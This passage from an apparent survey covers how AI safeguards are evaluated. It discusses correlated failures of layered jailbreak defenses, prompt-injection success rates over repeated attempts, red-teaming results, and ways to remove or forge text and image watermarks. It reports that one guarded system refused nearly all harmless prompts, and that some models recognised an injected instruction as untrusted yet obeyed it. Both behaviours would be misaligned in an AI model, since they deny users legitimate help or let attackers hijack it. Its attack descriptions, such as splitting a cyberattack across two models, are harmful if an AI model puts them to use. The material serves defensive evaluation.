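If no single defense is reliable, a developer can use several and hope that one catches what another misses. How well this works depends on whether they fail on the same inputs. If two layers let through shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of attacks, the share that passes both is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their failures. Two layers that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1% if their failures are independent, but 5.5% if the correlation is 0.5.

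In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested this with seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023. The safeguards included a filter for improbable text, two detectors that read the model's internal states, a version of SmoothLLM, and a separate guard model that classifies prompts and responses. An automated search combined fluent sentences into jailbreaks for 100 harmful requests and adapted them to each safeguard in turn.

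The search succeeded 74% of the time with no safeguard, 65% with the SmoothLLM version and 3% with the guard model. The other five safeguards made no measurable difference. The text filter had blocked every prompt with a fixed GCG-style suffix, but it blocked none of the fluent prompts.

Excluding pairs with the guard model, the correlations between safeguards ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Alotaibi and Ahmed found a similar correlation, 0.62, between the successes of two runs of the same attack on the undefended model. Most of the overlap between safeguards therefore seems to come from some requests being easier to jailbreak than others, rather than from a weakness the safeguards share.

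They also attacked the six weaker safeguards together, and the attack succeeded 57% of the time. The rate predicted from separate tests was 47%, the share of requests on which every safeguard had failed. The best single safeguard let through 65% of attacks, so combining the six helped, but less than half as much as predicted. On Llama 2, which refuses more readily, the same six let through 6.3% of attacks, against a prediction of 1.3%. A developer who tests each layer separately and combines the results can therefore overestimate how well the whole system works.

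Adding the guard model brought the success rate on Vicuna down to 2%, about the same as for the guard alone. The guard helped much less against another attack Alotaibi and Ahmed tried, in which a language model reads the target's replies and rewrites the request. This attack used about one-thirtieth as many attempts and was weaker overall. It succeeded 22% of the time against the undefended model and 19% of the time with the guard in place. The guard was good at recognizing the first attack's stock sentences, but it often classified the rewritten requests as harmless.

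The layers also blocked legitimate use. The full system refused 83 of 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to the harmful ones, while the model alone refused 8. On a separate set of 400 prompts for measuring excessive refusals, the full system refused 398.

### Training on more varied attacks

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, tried to build a defense that would withstand this kind of testing. They first retested seven of the twelve defenses on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. On average across the defenses, the most successful fixed attack worked 21.7% of the time and the most successful adaptive attack 41.8%. The gap may overstate the effect of adapting, because the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive attacks on only 40, which the researchers had selected for the undefended model's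 vulnerability on them.

They then trained the model on attacks from an automated attacker that earned a reward for each success. The attacker found two templates that worked and kept reusing them. Training on these made the model more vulnerable to one unfamiliar type of attack, whose success rate rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

Their defense, RETA, changes two things. It gives the attacker an additional reward for using strategies unlike its earlier ones, which makes the training examples more varied. It also requires the defended model to reason, before each tool call, about whether the action follows from the user's request, which the attacker can't change however it rewords the injection.

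He et al. tested RETA with six existing adaptive attacks. The strongest, a search modeled on the one by Nasr et al., succeeded in 23 of 40 cases against undefended Qwen3-4B but only 3 with RETA. The average success rate across the six attacks fell from 32.1% to 2.9%, and the model completed nearly as many ordinary tasks as it did without RETA. In some of the attacks that still succeeded, the model correctly described an instruction as untrusted and then carried it out anyway.

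The 2.9% is seven successes in 240 attempts. If each success was on a different case, an attacker who tried all six methods would succeed on 7 of the 40 cases, or 17.5%.

It is also unclear how strong the attacks were. On Llama-3.1-8B, the other model in the study, they succeeded only 14% of the time on average with no defense, even on cases chosen for being vulnerable. None of the six methods was designed for RETA, and the MELON experiment showed how much an attacker can gain from knowing the defense. The automated attacker used in RETA's training also developed its attacks only against the undefended model, so RETA, unlike the image classifiers that held up, was never trained on attacks aimed at it.

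## Released models under repeated attacks

Most of the defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke came from research papers. AI companies, often with outside testers, also attack their own products before release, and other people keep attacking them afterwards. These tests differ in how many tries the attacker gets, whether the attacker sees the model's replies, and how much skill and time go into the attack. Changing one of these can raise the success rate from a few percent to above 50%.

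### Success rates by number of attempts

An attacker whose first prompt injection fails can usually try another. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, cite tests of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

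If every attempt had the same chance $p$ of success, independent of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts would be

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With $p = 0.047$, the predictions are 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The first is a little too high and the second is far too high.

The likely reason is that some tasks are harder to attack than others. Let $p_x$ be the chance of success per attempt on task $x$. The average success rate within $k$ attempts is then

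$$1-\mathbb{E}_x\big[(1-p_x)^k\big].$$

For two or more attempts, this is always lower than the value the first formula gives for the average $p$, unless all tasks are equally hard. Attacks on the easy tasks succeed early, and further attempts on them add nothing to the total, while all hundred attempts may fail on the hardest tasks.

Assuming two groups of tasks is enough to reproduce the Opus 4.5 figures almost exactly. Suppose each attempt has a 7.5% chance of working on 63% of the tasks and no chance on the other 37%. The success rate would be 4.7% with one attempt, 34.1% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Attacks would succeed on about 90% of the vulnerable tasks within 30 attempts.

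Real tasks won't divide so neatly, and we can't tell from three numbers whether a task is immune or the attack works on it once in 10,000 tries. The curve would also flatten if the attempts were too similar, because an attack that failed the first time would tend to keep failing. So the 37% of tasks where every attempt failed may be safe only from this kind of attack.

Results also depend on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would exceed 99% after 25 tries. The 78.6% and 57.1% figures match 11 and 8 out of 14,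 and Anthropic's later computer-use tests have 14 scenarios. The apparent benefit of the safeguards therefore probably comes from three scenarios.

### Feedback and practice

*Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark by Jain, Hartmann and Li from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, measures how often attacks succeed when the attacker can respond to a model's replies. In each of 21 scenarios, one language model attacks another over 15 rounds. The attacker sees the replies to its earlier attacks, while the defender has no memory of previous rounds. Attacks succeeded 0% to 1% of the time in the first round and 8.3% to 19.0% of the time over all 15 rounds.

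This comparison gives the attacker feedback and more tries at once, much like the first step of the MELON experiment. Fifteen independent attempts with a 1% chance each would produce at least one success about 14% of the time, even if the attacker learned nothing between them. The attacker may also use the first round to probe the model, knowing that 14 more will follow. If so, the first-round figure understates what a good single attack could do. To isolate the value of feedback, the benchmark would need an attacker that gets 15 tries but never sees a reply.

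The benchmark gives clearer evidence that testing with a single attacker or reporting only an overall average can understate a model's vulnerability. Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone. Attacks had similar overall success rates against Claude Opus 4.6 (8.3%) and GPT-5.4 (11.1%), but in one scenario they succeeded 60% of the time against Opus 4.6 and only 7% against GPT-5.4. The 60% rate matters much more than the 8.3% average to an attacker who can choose the scenario.

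Developing new attacks can matter more than repeating existing ones. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, tested an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack hijacked the agent 11% of the time. Red-teamers then developed new attacks, the strongest of which succeeded 81% of the time. A developer who had tested only with the existing attacks would have underestimated the hijacking rate by a factor of about seven.

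When an attacker can't see how the victim's agent responds, any feedback has to come from practice beforehand. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker in this position who wants an agent built on Google's Gemini to send out a user's private data. The attacker controls something the agent will read, such as an email, but doesn't know the private data and can't choose the user's request. Before sending the email, the attacker can try attacks on Gemini and see its outputs and, in some tests, its output probabilities.

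The attacker practises on made-up conversations and secrets to find one text that works on as many real ones as possible. Shi and colleagues focus on such attacks because an attacker can make one with little effort and use it on many people. The Opus 4.5 figures for ten and a hundred attempts describe a more persistent attacker, who succeeds on a task if any attempt works. Someone who sends the same email to 10,000 people can do a lot of damage even if the attack works on a small share of them, while someone after one company's files needs only one of many attempts to work.

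Shi and colleagues found that small changes to an attack could defeat many of the defenses that had done well on their static tests. More capable models were sometimes easier to attack, because a model that follows instructions better may also follow an attacker's better. Training on attacks made Gemini harder to hijack without noticeably reducing its other abilities, but the researchers consider this insufficient by itself. They tested the model directly, without the extra protections in Google's products.

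### Prompt-injection tests of Claude Fable 5.1

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which came out in September, includes prompt-injection tests with several kinds of attacker. (Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reviewed its system card in November.) The table gives the results for Fable 5.1 without Anthropic's extra safeguards against prompt injection.

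| Test | Where the attacks came from | Attempts per scenario | Success per attempt | Success within all attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixed agent tasks | Public contests against other models | 15 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Web browsing | Tests on Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 scenarios |
| Computer use | Automated attacker tuned on the test scenarios | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 scenarios |
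| Coding, older attacker | Automated attacker trained on the same scenarios against earlier Claude models | 200 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 scenarios |
| Coding, newer attacker | The same, with longer training and more varied attacks | 200 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 scenarios |

The security company Gray Swan made both coding attackers and tested them on the same 40 scenarios with the same number of attempts. The newer attacker was far more successful, and its success rate per attempt against another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, was 90.93%, compared with 2.68% for the older one. The older attacker had made Opus 5 look safer than Fable 5.1, but the newer one succeeded more often against Opus 5 than against Fable 5.1. So testing with a weak attacker can rank models in the wrong order, as well as make them all look safer than they are.

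The number of scenarios broken was an earlier sign of Opus 5's vulnerability than the success rate. The older attacker's success rate against Opus 5 was only 2.68%, but with 200 attempts it broke 27 of the 40 scenarios. The newer attacker broke all 40.

Anthropic can add a probe, a separate check that looks for planted instructions in retrieved content before the model acts on it. With probes, the newer attacker's success rate per attempt fell to 12.80% for Fable 5.1 and 18.21% for Opus 5. But over 200 attempts, it still succeeded in 36 scenarios for Fable 5.1 and all 40 for Opus 5. The probes are therefore much more useful against an attacker who gets only a few tries.

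Anthropic calls the assumptions behind these tests deliberately permissive, because real attackers don't usually know the exact setup they are attacking, and repeated attempts make them easier to detect. The first reason is less convincing, since an attacker can often practise on a copy of a common setup. The assumptions were also strict in one respect, because the older attacker trained against earlier Claude models and ran unchanged on the new ones, so it couldn't learn their particular weaknesses.

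### A safeguard that weakened another

Most of the successful attacks in the coding tests happened because of a safeguard that sends some queries to an older model. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, it added classifiers to prevent misuse such as cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers queries on some topics instead. Fable 5.1 has a similar arrangement.

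The coding scenarios often triggered the cybersecurity classifier. In the test with the newer attacker, about 64% of requests to Fable 5.1 went to Opus 4.8, and every successful attack was among them. This implies that about 89% of attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded. Fable 5.1 answered the other 2,826 requests itself, and none of the attacks on it worked.

This doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 could withstand the attacks that reached Opus 4.8. The classifier determined which requests each model received, so the two models may have faced different attacks. But a user of the product can get either model, and the safeguard against misuse often switched the work to one that was easier to hijack. Testing Fable 5.1 alone would not have shown this. Anthropic is working on how the classifiers interact.

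The browser results need similar caution. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, no attack succeeded in any of the 110 scenarios. But the attacks came from tests on Opus 4.7, and the system card mentions no attempt to adapt them to those safeguards.

Where attacks come from also affects comparisons between companies. For the test on mixed agent tasks, Gray Swan took attacks from its public contests, selecting 1,804 that had worked on several models. After 15 attempts, the success rate was 1.0% for Fable 5.1 and 9.2% for the best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash. For most of the other companies' models, it was between 24% and 53%. Anthropic leaves out models that contestants had targeted, because attacks tailored to a model make it look worse than the others. That makes the comparison fairer, but it also means every model in it faced attacks written for a different model.

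### Hours of red-teaming

In a jailbreak, the attacker talks to the model directly and sees every reply, so testers can spend months refining an attack. Anthropic ran this kind of test on a large scale for *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a system that filters prompts and replies. Its researchers wrote a list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content, had a language model generate examples of each, and trained the filters on them.

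Anthropic first offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could find a *universal jailbreak*, in this case a single method that got detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and nobody succeeded. But this version of the system refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

In February 2025 Anthropic put a less restrictive version of the system online as a public demonstration with eight questions. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four people got past all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak. That is about one complete success per 900 hours, although the demonstration shows only what these participants could do in a week. Because the two versions differed, the later successes don't show that the first version would also have failed with more time.

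Later attackers automated much of this work. In 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute published *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, an automated search method that found universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers. The search triggers the filters many times before it succeeds, so a company that watches for repeated blocks from the same users has a chance to stop it, even if the filters would miss the final prompt.

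The institute's own tests suggest that more effort by developers can make jailbreaks much harder to find. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reported that the institute's testers had jailbroken every system they tried, but that the time needed for some models had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. Getting help with biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. A model's general capability was only weakly correlated with its resistance to jailbreaks ($R^2 = 0.097$). Davies attributes the improvement to engineering work on safeguards.

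A company can also block a particular jailbreak once it knows about it. One jailbreak of Fable 5 led the US government to impose export controls. The model returned in July with a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. That figure covers one known technique and doesn't measure how an attacker would do with repeated attempts. If each try had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred tries, though the Opus 4.5 results show how misleading that calculation can be.

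### Partial help from a protected model

Anthropic hired outside testers to try to get past Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards. One company, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests, trying to make the model reproduce attacks on software with publicly known flaws. It didn't get a working attack from Fable 5.1 alone and found no universal jailbreak.

If universal jailbreaks for Fable 5.1 were as rare as complete successes in the 2025 demonstration, a 74-hour test would have only about an 8% chance of finding one. This estimate is rough because the tasks differed and professional testers may work faster than contest participants. Still, 74 hours without finding a universal jailbreak is modest evidence that none exists.

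In four of Trajectory Labs' sessions, the testers produced a working attack by also using a second, less capable model. They asked Fable 5.1 for pieces of work that looked harmless on their own, and used the other model for the steps that turned them into an attack. Anthropic points out that its policy allows the individual requests. It also expects that less capable models could produce comparable results without Fable 5.1, but reports no test of this. Whether these sessions count as failures depends on the threat model, because the safeguards kept Fable 5.1 from producing a complete attack but not from contributing to one.

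Anthropic also runs an automated attacker that can call the protected model up to 400 times. It detects when the safeguards block a request and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. A program then checks whether the harmful task succeeded, which avoids disagreement over how dangerous a reply is. In this test, Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5.

Developers often dispute jailbreaks that outsiders announce. When a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic said that the model had not produced some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general information from public sources, according to SecurityWeek. Testers therefore have to specify how much useful help an output must give to count as a successful jailbreak.

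### The price of a jailbreak

The research nonprofit FAR.AI compared four companies' models by estimating how much it would cost to find a reliable jailbreak for each. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) started with 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

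| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimated the cost for Grok 4.5 at $24 for cyber threats alone. The estimates leave out the cost of developing FAR.AI's tools, which the attacker is assumed to have already. But an attacker who knows what tends to work would need far fewer tries. Of the expert's combinations, 77% were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. The expert had not tailored the combinations to any particular model, so this advantage came from general experience.

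The automated scoring probably missed some jailbreaks too. In a check against human judgments, it missed 23.6% of successful responses and wrongly counted 2.3% of unsuccessful ones as successful. A jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests could therefore score only about 69%, too low to count as universal.

For the two strongest models, 1,000 random tries found no universal jailbreaks, but at 95% confidence, up to 0.3% of all combinations could still be universal jailbreaks. If the sample was representative, that could mean as many as 300,000 in a pool of 100 million. The $14,000 figure is an estimate of the minimum an attacker would have to spend to find one by random search.

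A more important limit is that all of these attacks were static. Timm and colleagues excluded methods that adjust an attack in response to the target, including Boundary Point Jailbreaking, because running them for so many combinations and requests would have cost too much. They note that such methods can be especially effective against the most robust models, where static attacks stop making progress. The leaderboard is therefore good evidence that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were easy to jailbreak in July 2026. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, it shows only that they resisted these 1,500 combinations. FAR.AI accordingly presents the standard it published alongside the leaderboard as only a minimum.

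Static attacks are often enough to expose a weak model. In early 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania had tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on DeepSeek R1, and all 50 worked. By May 2026, a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, refused every harmful request that FAR.AI's testers made directly. But three jailbreaks tried on the same model in *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) succeeded on 98% to 100% of requests in every area tested.

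The three attacks took about 15, 45 and 150 minutes of work. The quickest was a jailbreak that someone had already posted on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked unchanged on every request, so the attacker needed no feedback from V4-Pro and no knowledge of its safeguards. DeepSeek could have found the problem before release by running a publicly available attack on its own model.

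## Watermarks for AI-generated text and images

A *watermark* is a signal hidden in a model's text or images that a detector can find. It makes the output recognizable afterwards, whereas the safeguards on released models are meant to keep a model from doing something harmful. People who want to remove a watermark have an advantage over jailbreakers, because they can alter the output on their own computers as often as they like without the provider noticing. But they often can't tell when the signal is gone.

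Companies have begun to rely on watermarks. In August 2026 Google made the visible marks on its AI-generated media optional but kept SynthID, its invisible watermark (Bonk 2026, *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content*). Sizov (2026) reported on the Ukrainian site InternetUA that Anthropic had decided to watermark the text and files Claude produces, to comply with EU rules.

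### The green-list watermark

A language model writes one token at a time, and usually several tokens would do. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, used this freedom to hide a signal:

1. The previous token sets the starting point of a random number generator, together with a secret key if the provider wants to keep the watermark private.
2. The generator divides the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list.
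3. The system slightly raises the model's score for every green token, and the model then chooses as usual.

The model therefore uses more green tokens than expected by chance. When only one continuation makes sense, as with "Obama" after "Barack", the small increase has almost no effect, so predictable text carries little of the signal.

The detector recreates the lists and counts the green tokens. If $G$ of the $T$ tokens are green and the green list holds a share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary, the *z-score* is

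$$z = \frac{G-\gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}.$$

The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which a text's count of green tokens exceeds the count expected in unmarked text. If half the vocabulary is green, someone who writes 200 tokens without knowing the lists will use about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of about 7. A text with 140 green tokens has a z-score of about 5.7. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of 4, which unmarked text exceeds about 3 times in 100,000. If a rewrite leaves 120 green tokens, the score falls to about 2.8 and the detector misses the text. Lowering the threshold to 2.8 would catch it but would also flag about 1 in 400 texts written by people.

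In tests with a small model, watermarked 200-token passages had about 160 green tokens on average, and the detector caught 98.4% of the passages.

### Tests with fixed edits

To test robustness, Kirchenbauer and colleagues had another language model replace words at random positions. Replacing up to 10% of the words barely affected detection. Raising the limit to 30% weakened the watermark more but also tripled the text's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts it. The model making the replacements had no information about which tokens were green.

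They also calculated what an attacker who knew the lists could do to a 1,000-token text made up entirely of green tokens. Each replacement can turn two tokens red, because a token also determines the list for the next one. Changing 200 tokens can therefore leave only 600 green, but that still gives a z-score of 6.3. To evade detection, the attacker would have to change about a quarter of the text. The attacker in this calculation is adaptive but only replaces individual tokens, and a full paraphrase can change far more than a quarter of them.

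Other early tests of text watermarks used typos, synonyms, swapped words, translation into another language and back, or a general-purpose paraphrasing model. Developers of image watermarks use a similar list of edits. *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) describes Google's mark as designed to survive cropping, compression, filters and screenshots. "Robust" in such evaluations means that the signal survives a set of edits chosen without studying the detector. These tests help predict whether a watermark will survive ordinary editing and sharing, but they are much less informative about whether it will survive someone trying to remove it.

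### A paraphraser trained to remove watermarks

*Optimizing Adaptive Attacks against Watermarks for Language Models* (Diaa, Aremu and Lukas, 2024) studies an attacker who wants to use a provider's model to generate text without a detectable watermark. The attacker knows how the watermark works but doesn't have the key or the model's parameters. While training the attack, they see no text from the provider and can't use its detector.

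Such an attacker can still practise on text they watermark themselves. The researchers watermarked text from a small open model, using keys they had generated, and trained a paraphraser to produce good rewrites that their own detector missed. Because they trained it on many random keys, the paraphraser didn't need the provider's key. The whole process took less than seven hours on one graphics processor and cost under $10.

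They tested four watermarks and counted a mark as removed if the detector missed it at a setting that flags 1% of unmarked text. This setting is more sensitive than a threshold of 4 and would still catch the rewrite with 120 green tokens. On text from Llama 2 13B, paraphrasers removed the watermark at least 96.6% of the time when trained against that same watermark, and at least 94.3% of the time when trained against a different one.

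The table gives results for one of the four watermarks, called Exp, on text from the larger Llama 3.1 70B.

| Attack | Share of texts that evaded detection |
| --- | --- |
| Contractions, swapped words or synonyms | under 20% |
| Paraphrase by Llama 2 7B, no special training | 61.8% |
| Paraphrase by GPT-3.5, no special training | 86.1% |
| Llama 2 7B trained against a different watermark | 90.9% to 97.6% |
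| Qwen2.5 7B trained against Exp | 97.3% |

A designer who tested Exp only with the simple edits would conclude that it survives more than 80% of the time, but it survives only about 3% of the time against an inexpensive trained attack. Knowing the exact watermark helped the attacker little. Diaa and colleagues suggest this is because all four watermarks work on individual tokens, so rewriting that disrupts one also disrupts the others. A provider would therefore gain little by hiding which of these watermarks it uses. An attack trained on a different watermark is oblivious to the one it faces, but it is far stronger than the fixed edits because it learned from a similar target.

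One of their examples, a passage about *Don Quixote* with a green-list watermark, shows the effect of training the paraphraser. The original passage had 163 green and 36 red tokens, for a z-score of 9.0. An untrained paraphraser left 125 green and 69 red, which lowered the score to 4.0, right at Kirchenbauer and colleagues' threshold. The trained paraphraser left 81 green and 78 red, for a score of 0.2.

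Language models rated the trained paraphraser's text about as highly as the untrained one's. Diaa and colleagues caution that such ratings are noisy and may differ from people's. The test prompts asked for book reports, stories and fake news, which can be reworded freely. The study didn't cover code or question answering.

### Removing marks from images

The largest public test of image watermarks was "Erasing the Invisible", a contest at the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. In each of its two tracks, contestants tried to remove watermarks from 300 images. In the "beige-box" track, they knew the watermarking method but not its parameters, and in the "black-box" track they knew nothing about it. They scored well if the image still looked good and the detector, set to a 0.1% false-positive rate, missed the watermark.

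*First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (2025) describes how the winning team attacked a watermark called StegaStamp. The team produced its own training images and taught a neural network to remove the mark, much as Diaa and colleagues practised on their own text. *Watermark Overwriting Attack on StegaStamp algorithm* (2025) reports that the entry that came fifth out of 65 removed StegaStamp from all 150 of its test images with little loss of quality.

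*Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (2026) points out that contestants in a contest to remove watermarks did better when they knew the watermarking method. It also found that attackers often don't need a sophisticated method, because adding a second watermark to an image tends to erase the first. This pattern appeared across 48 pairings of attacking and original watermarks. Whoever adds the last watermark can then plausibly claim to have made the image.

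Google's SynthID has also failed in outside tests. Researchers at the University of Waterloo developed UnMarker, which finds unusual frequencies in an image and distorts them. They reasoned that any invisible, durable watermark must alter these frequencies, so an attacker doesn't need to know which watermark an image carries. According to the university's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes*, UnMarker worked more than half the time across several systems, including SynthID and Meta's Stable Signature. The release doesn't give a separate rate for SynthID.

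*MarkNull* (2026) tested SynthID on 20 images from Google's Imagen 3. The watermark withstood one older attack but failed badly against more advanced ones. With so small a sample, even removing the mark from every image would show only that the true success rate is probably above 86%. The paper attributes the weakness to SynthID adding its mark after the image is finished. Google's *SynthID-Image* (2025) acknowledges that such systems are much easier to attack if the attacker has both the original and the marked version of an image.

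Google doesn't publish the SynthID detector, so *MarkNull* used Gemini to check whether each altered image still had the mark. Anyone can do the same, since Google presents Gemini and its search engine as ways for the public to check images. Attackers can therefore get the feedback that Diaa and colleagues' attacker lacked, unless Google limits or monitors the queries. Access to a detector helps attackers but doesn't guarantee that they can remove the mark. An earlier contest, which ended in 2006, also let attackers query a detector online. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2008) reports that after a month and 1,000 submissions, nine people had beaten the detector on the first of three images and nobody had beaten it on all three.

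### Forging a watermark

Instead of removing a watermark so that the detector misses AI-generated content, an attacker may forge one so that the detector attributes content to a model that never produced it. The attacker could then blame a company for hateful text or make a genuine photo look AI-generated.

An attacker usually has to learn a text watermark's pattern before forging it, as *MarkSec* (2026) explains. One way is to train another model on watermarked text until it reproduces the pattern. *DITTO* (2025) did this successfully with a green-list watermark and SynthID's text watermark, which work quite differently. The attacker may not need much text. In *RLSpoofer* (2026), a small model trained on 100 pairs of texts forged one watermark 62% of the time, compared with 6% for an earlier method using 10,000 examples.

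The evidence for images is thinner. A developer has published code, based on about 200 images from Gemini, that supposedly weakens SynthID marks and copies them into other images. Google disputes this and says the tool can't reliably remove the mark, according to AI Directory's *developer claims google synthid watermark can be copied or weakened*.

Protection against removal can make forgery easier. If each green list depends on only the previous token, an attacker who reads enough output can work out which tokens the model favors after common words. If the list depends on the previous five tokens, there are far too many combinations to learn this way. But changing one word then scrambles the lists for the next five tokens, so paraphrasing removes the watermark more easily. *PASA* (2026) credits Shen and colleagues with identifying this trade-off and proposing ways to reduce it.

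Another kind of forgery requires no knowledge of the pattern. The attacker changes a few words of watermarked text so that it means something else, for example by inserting hate speech. A watermark that survives small edits will often survive these too. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking* (2025) describes one response, training the system to react to changes in meaning but not to harmless rewording. *TANGO* (2026) notes that other designers embed a digital signature in the text so that nobody without the provider's key can sign new text.

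Carmona, Irureta and colleagues (2026) combined the threats of erasure and forgery in *Know the Design, Pick the Attack*. Their attacker reads the published design, then erases watermarks that are hard to learn and forges those that survive rewording. Every existing watermark they compared failed. Their own watermark takes its key from the grammar of the previous sentence, which rewording changes little. It lost about half of its signal, while the best alternative lost two thirds. If the signal grows with the square root of the text's length, as a green-list score does, making up for these losses would take about four times as much text for the new watermark and nine times as much for the alternative. Nobody outside the team has yet reported an attack designed for the new watermark.

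### Whether any watermark can resist removal

The failures so far could mean that designers need better watermarks. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, argue that the problem is more basic. They call a watermark *strong* if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without making the content much worse, and *weak* if it withstands only a specified set of changes. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible if the attacker has two abilities:

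- The attacker can judge whether a response to the prompt is as good as the original.
- The attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality and that, when repeated, can lead from any good response to any other.

The attacker makes a small change, keeps it if the quality hasn't dropped, and repeats. After enough steps, the result no longer depends on where the attacker started, so it contains no trace of the key. The detector then flags it no more often than it flags unmarked text. If $\epsilon_{\text{pos}}$ is the false positive rate and $\epsilon_{\text{dist}}$ measures how much the result still depends on the starting text, the attack succeeds with probability at least

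$$(1-\epsilon_{\text{pos}})(1-\epsilon_{\text{dist}}).$$

The simplest version of the theorem guarantees only about half of this, because its assumptions cover only responses of at least median quality.

This attacker has no key, never queries the detector and doesn't know which watermark the provider uses, so the attack is oblivious in the machine-learning sense. Its only feedback comes from judging quality. Zhang and colleagues tried it on 200-token news passages with three text watermarks. The average score of a green-list watermark fell from 6.2 to 1.6, and the other two fell from 8.2 to 1.5 and from 3.5 to 0.7. GPT-4 rated the altered text only slightly worse than the original, though this comparison included only texts whose watermark the attack had removed.

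The first assumption rests on the idea that checking an answer is no harder than writing one. The judge made a real difference in the experiment, since the small model that proposed the changes wrote much worse text by itself, and GPT-4 strongly preferred the watermarked version in all 40 comparisons. But news passages mainly have to read well. Someone who wants a correct legal brief and can't tell whether it is correct has no such judge. The attack also preserves quality but not meaning, so a student who needs any good essay can use the result, while someone who needs a particular argument or picture may not be able to.

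The second assumption clearly fails when a question has only one good answer. Zhang and colleagues reply that such an answer can't carry a watermark either, since a watermark needs several good answers to choose from. That is true, but even when there are many good answers, small changes may not connect them. An attacker who rearranges a chronological essay by theme, one sentence at a time, may have to pass through muddled drafts that a quality check would reject. Even when a path exists, the theorem doesn't say how long it is, so the attack could take an impractical number of steps. In practice, though, the attacker only has to change the output until the detector no longer finds the watermark, and this was feasible on the tested watermarks.

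### Guarantees for limited edits

The impossibility result does not rule out weak watermarks, and some of these have proven guarantees. In *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users*, Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach (2024) noticed that earlier proofs covered only a single response to a prompt chosen in advance. Real users ask follow-up questions and combine passages from several answers.

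A watermarking guarantee for one response doesn't extend to a user who chooses later prompts after seeing earlier responses. Suppose a system adds a watermark unless the prompt already contains watermarked text. This works for any prompt fixed in advance, but a user can paste the first response into a second prompt and get an answer with no watermark.

Cohen and colleagues divide each response into *blocks*, passages with enough unpredictability to carry a mark. Let $T_i$ be the model's response to prompt $Q_i$, and $\hat T$ the text the user finally puts together. Their guarantee applies when

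$$\sum_i \text{NumBlocks}(\hat T; Q_i, T_i) \ge k,$$

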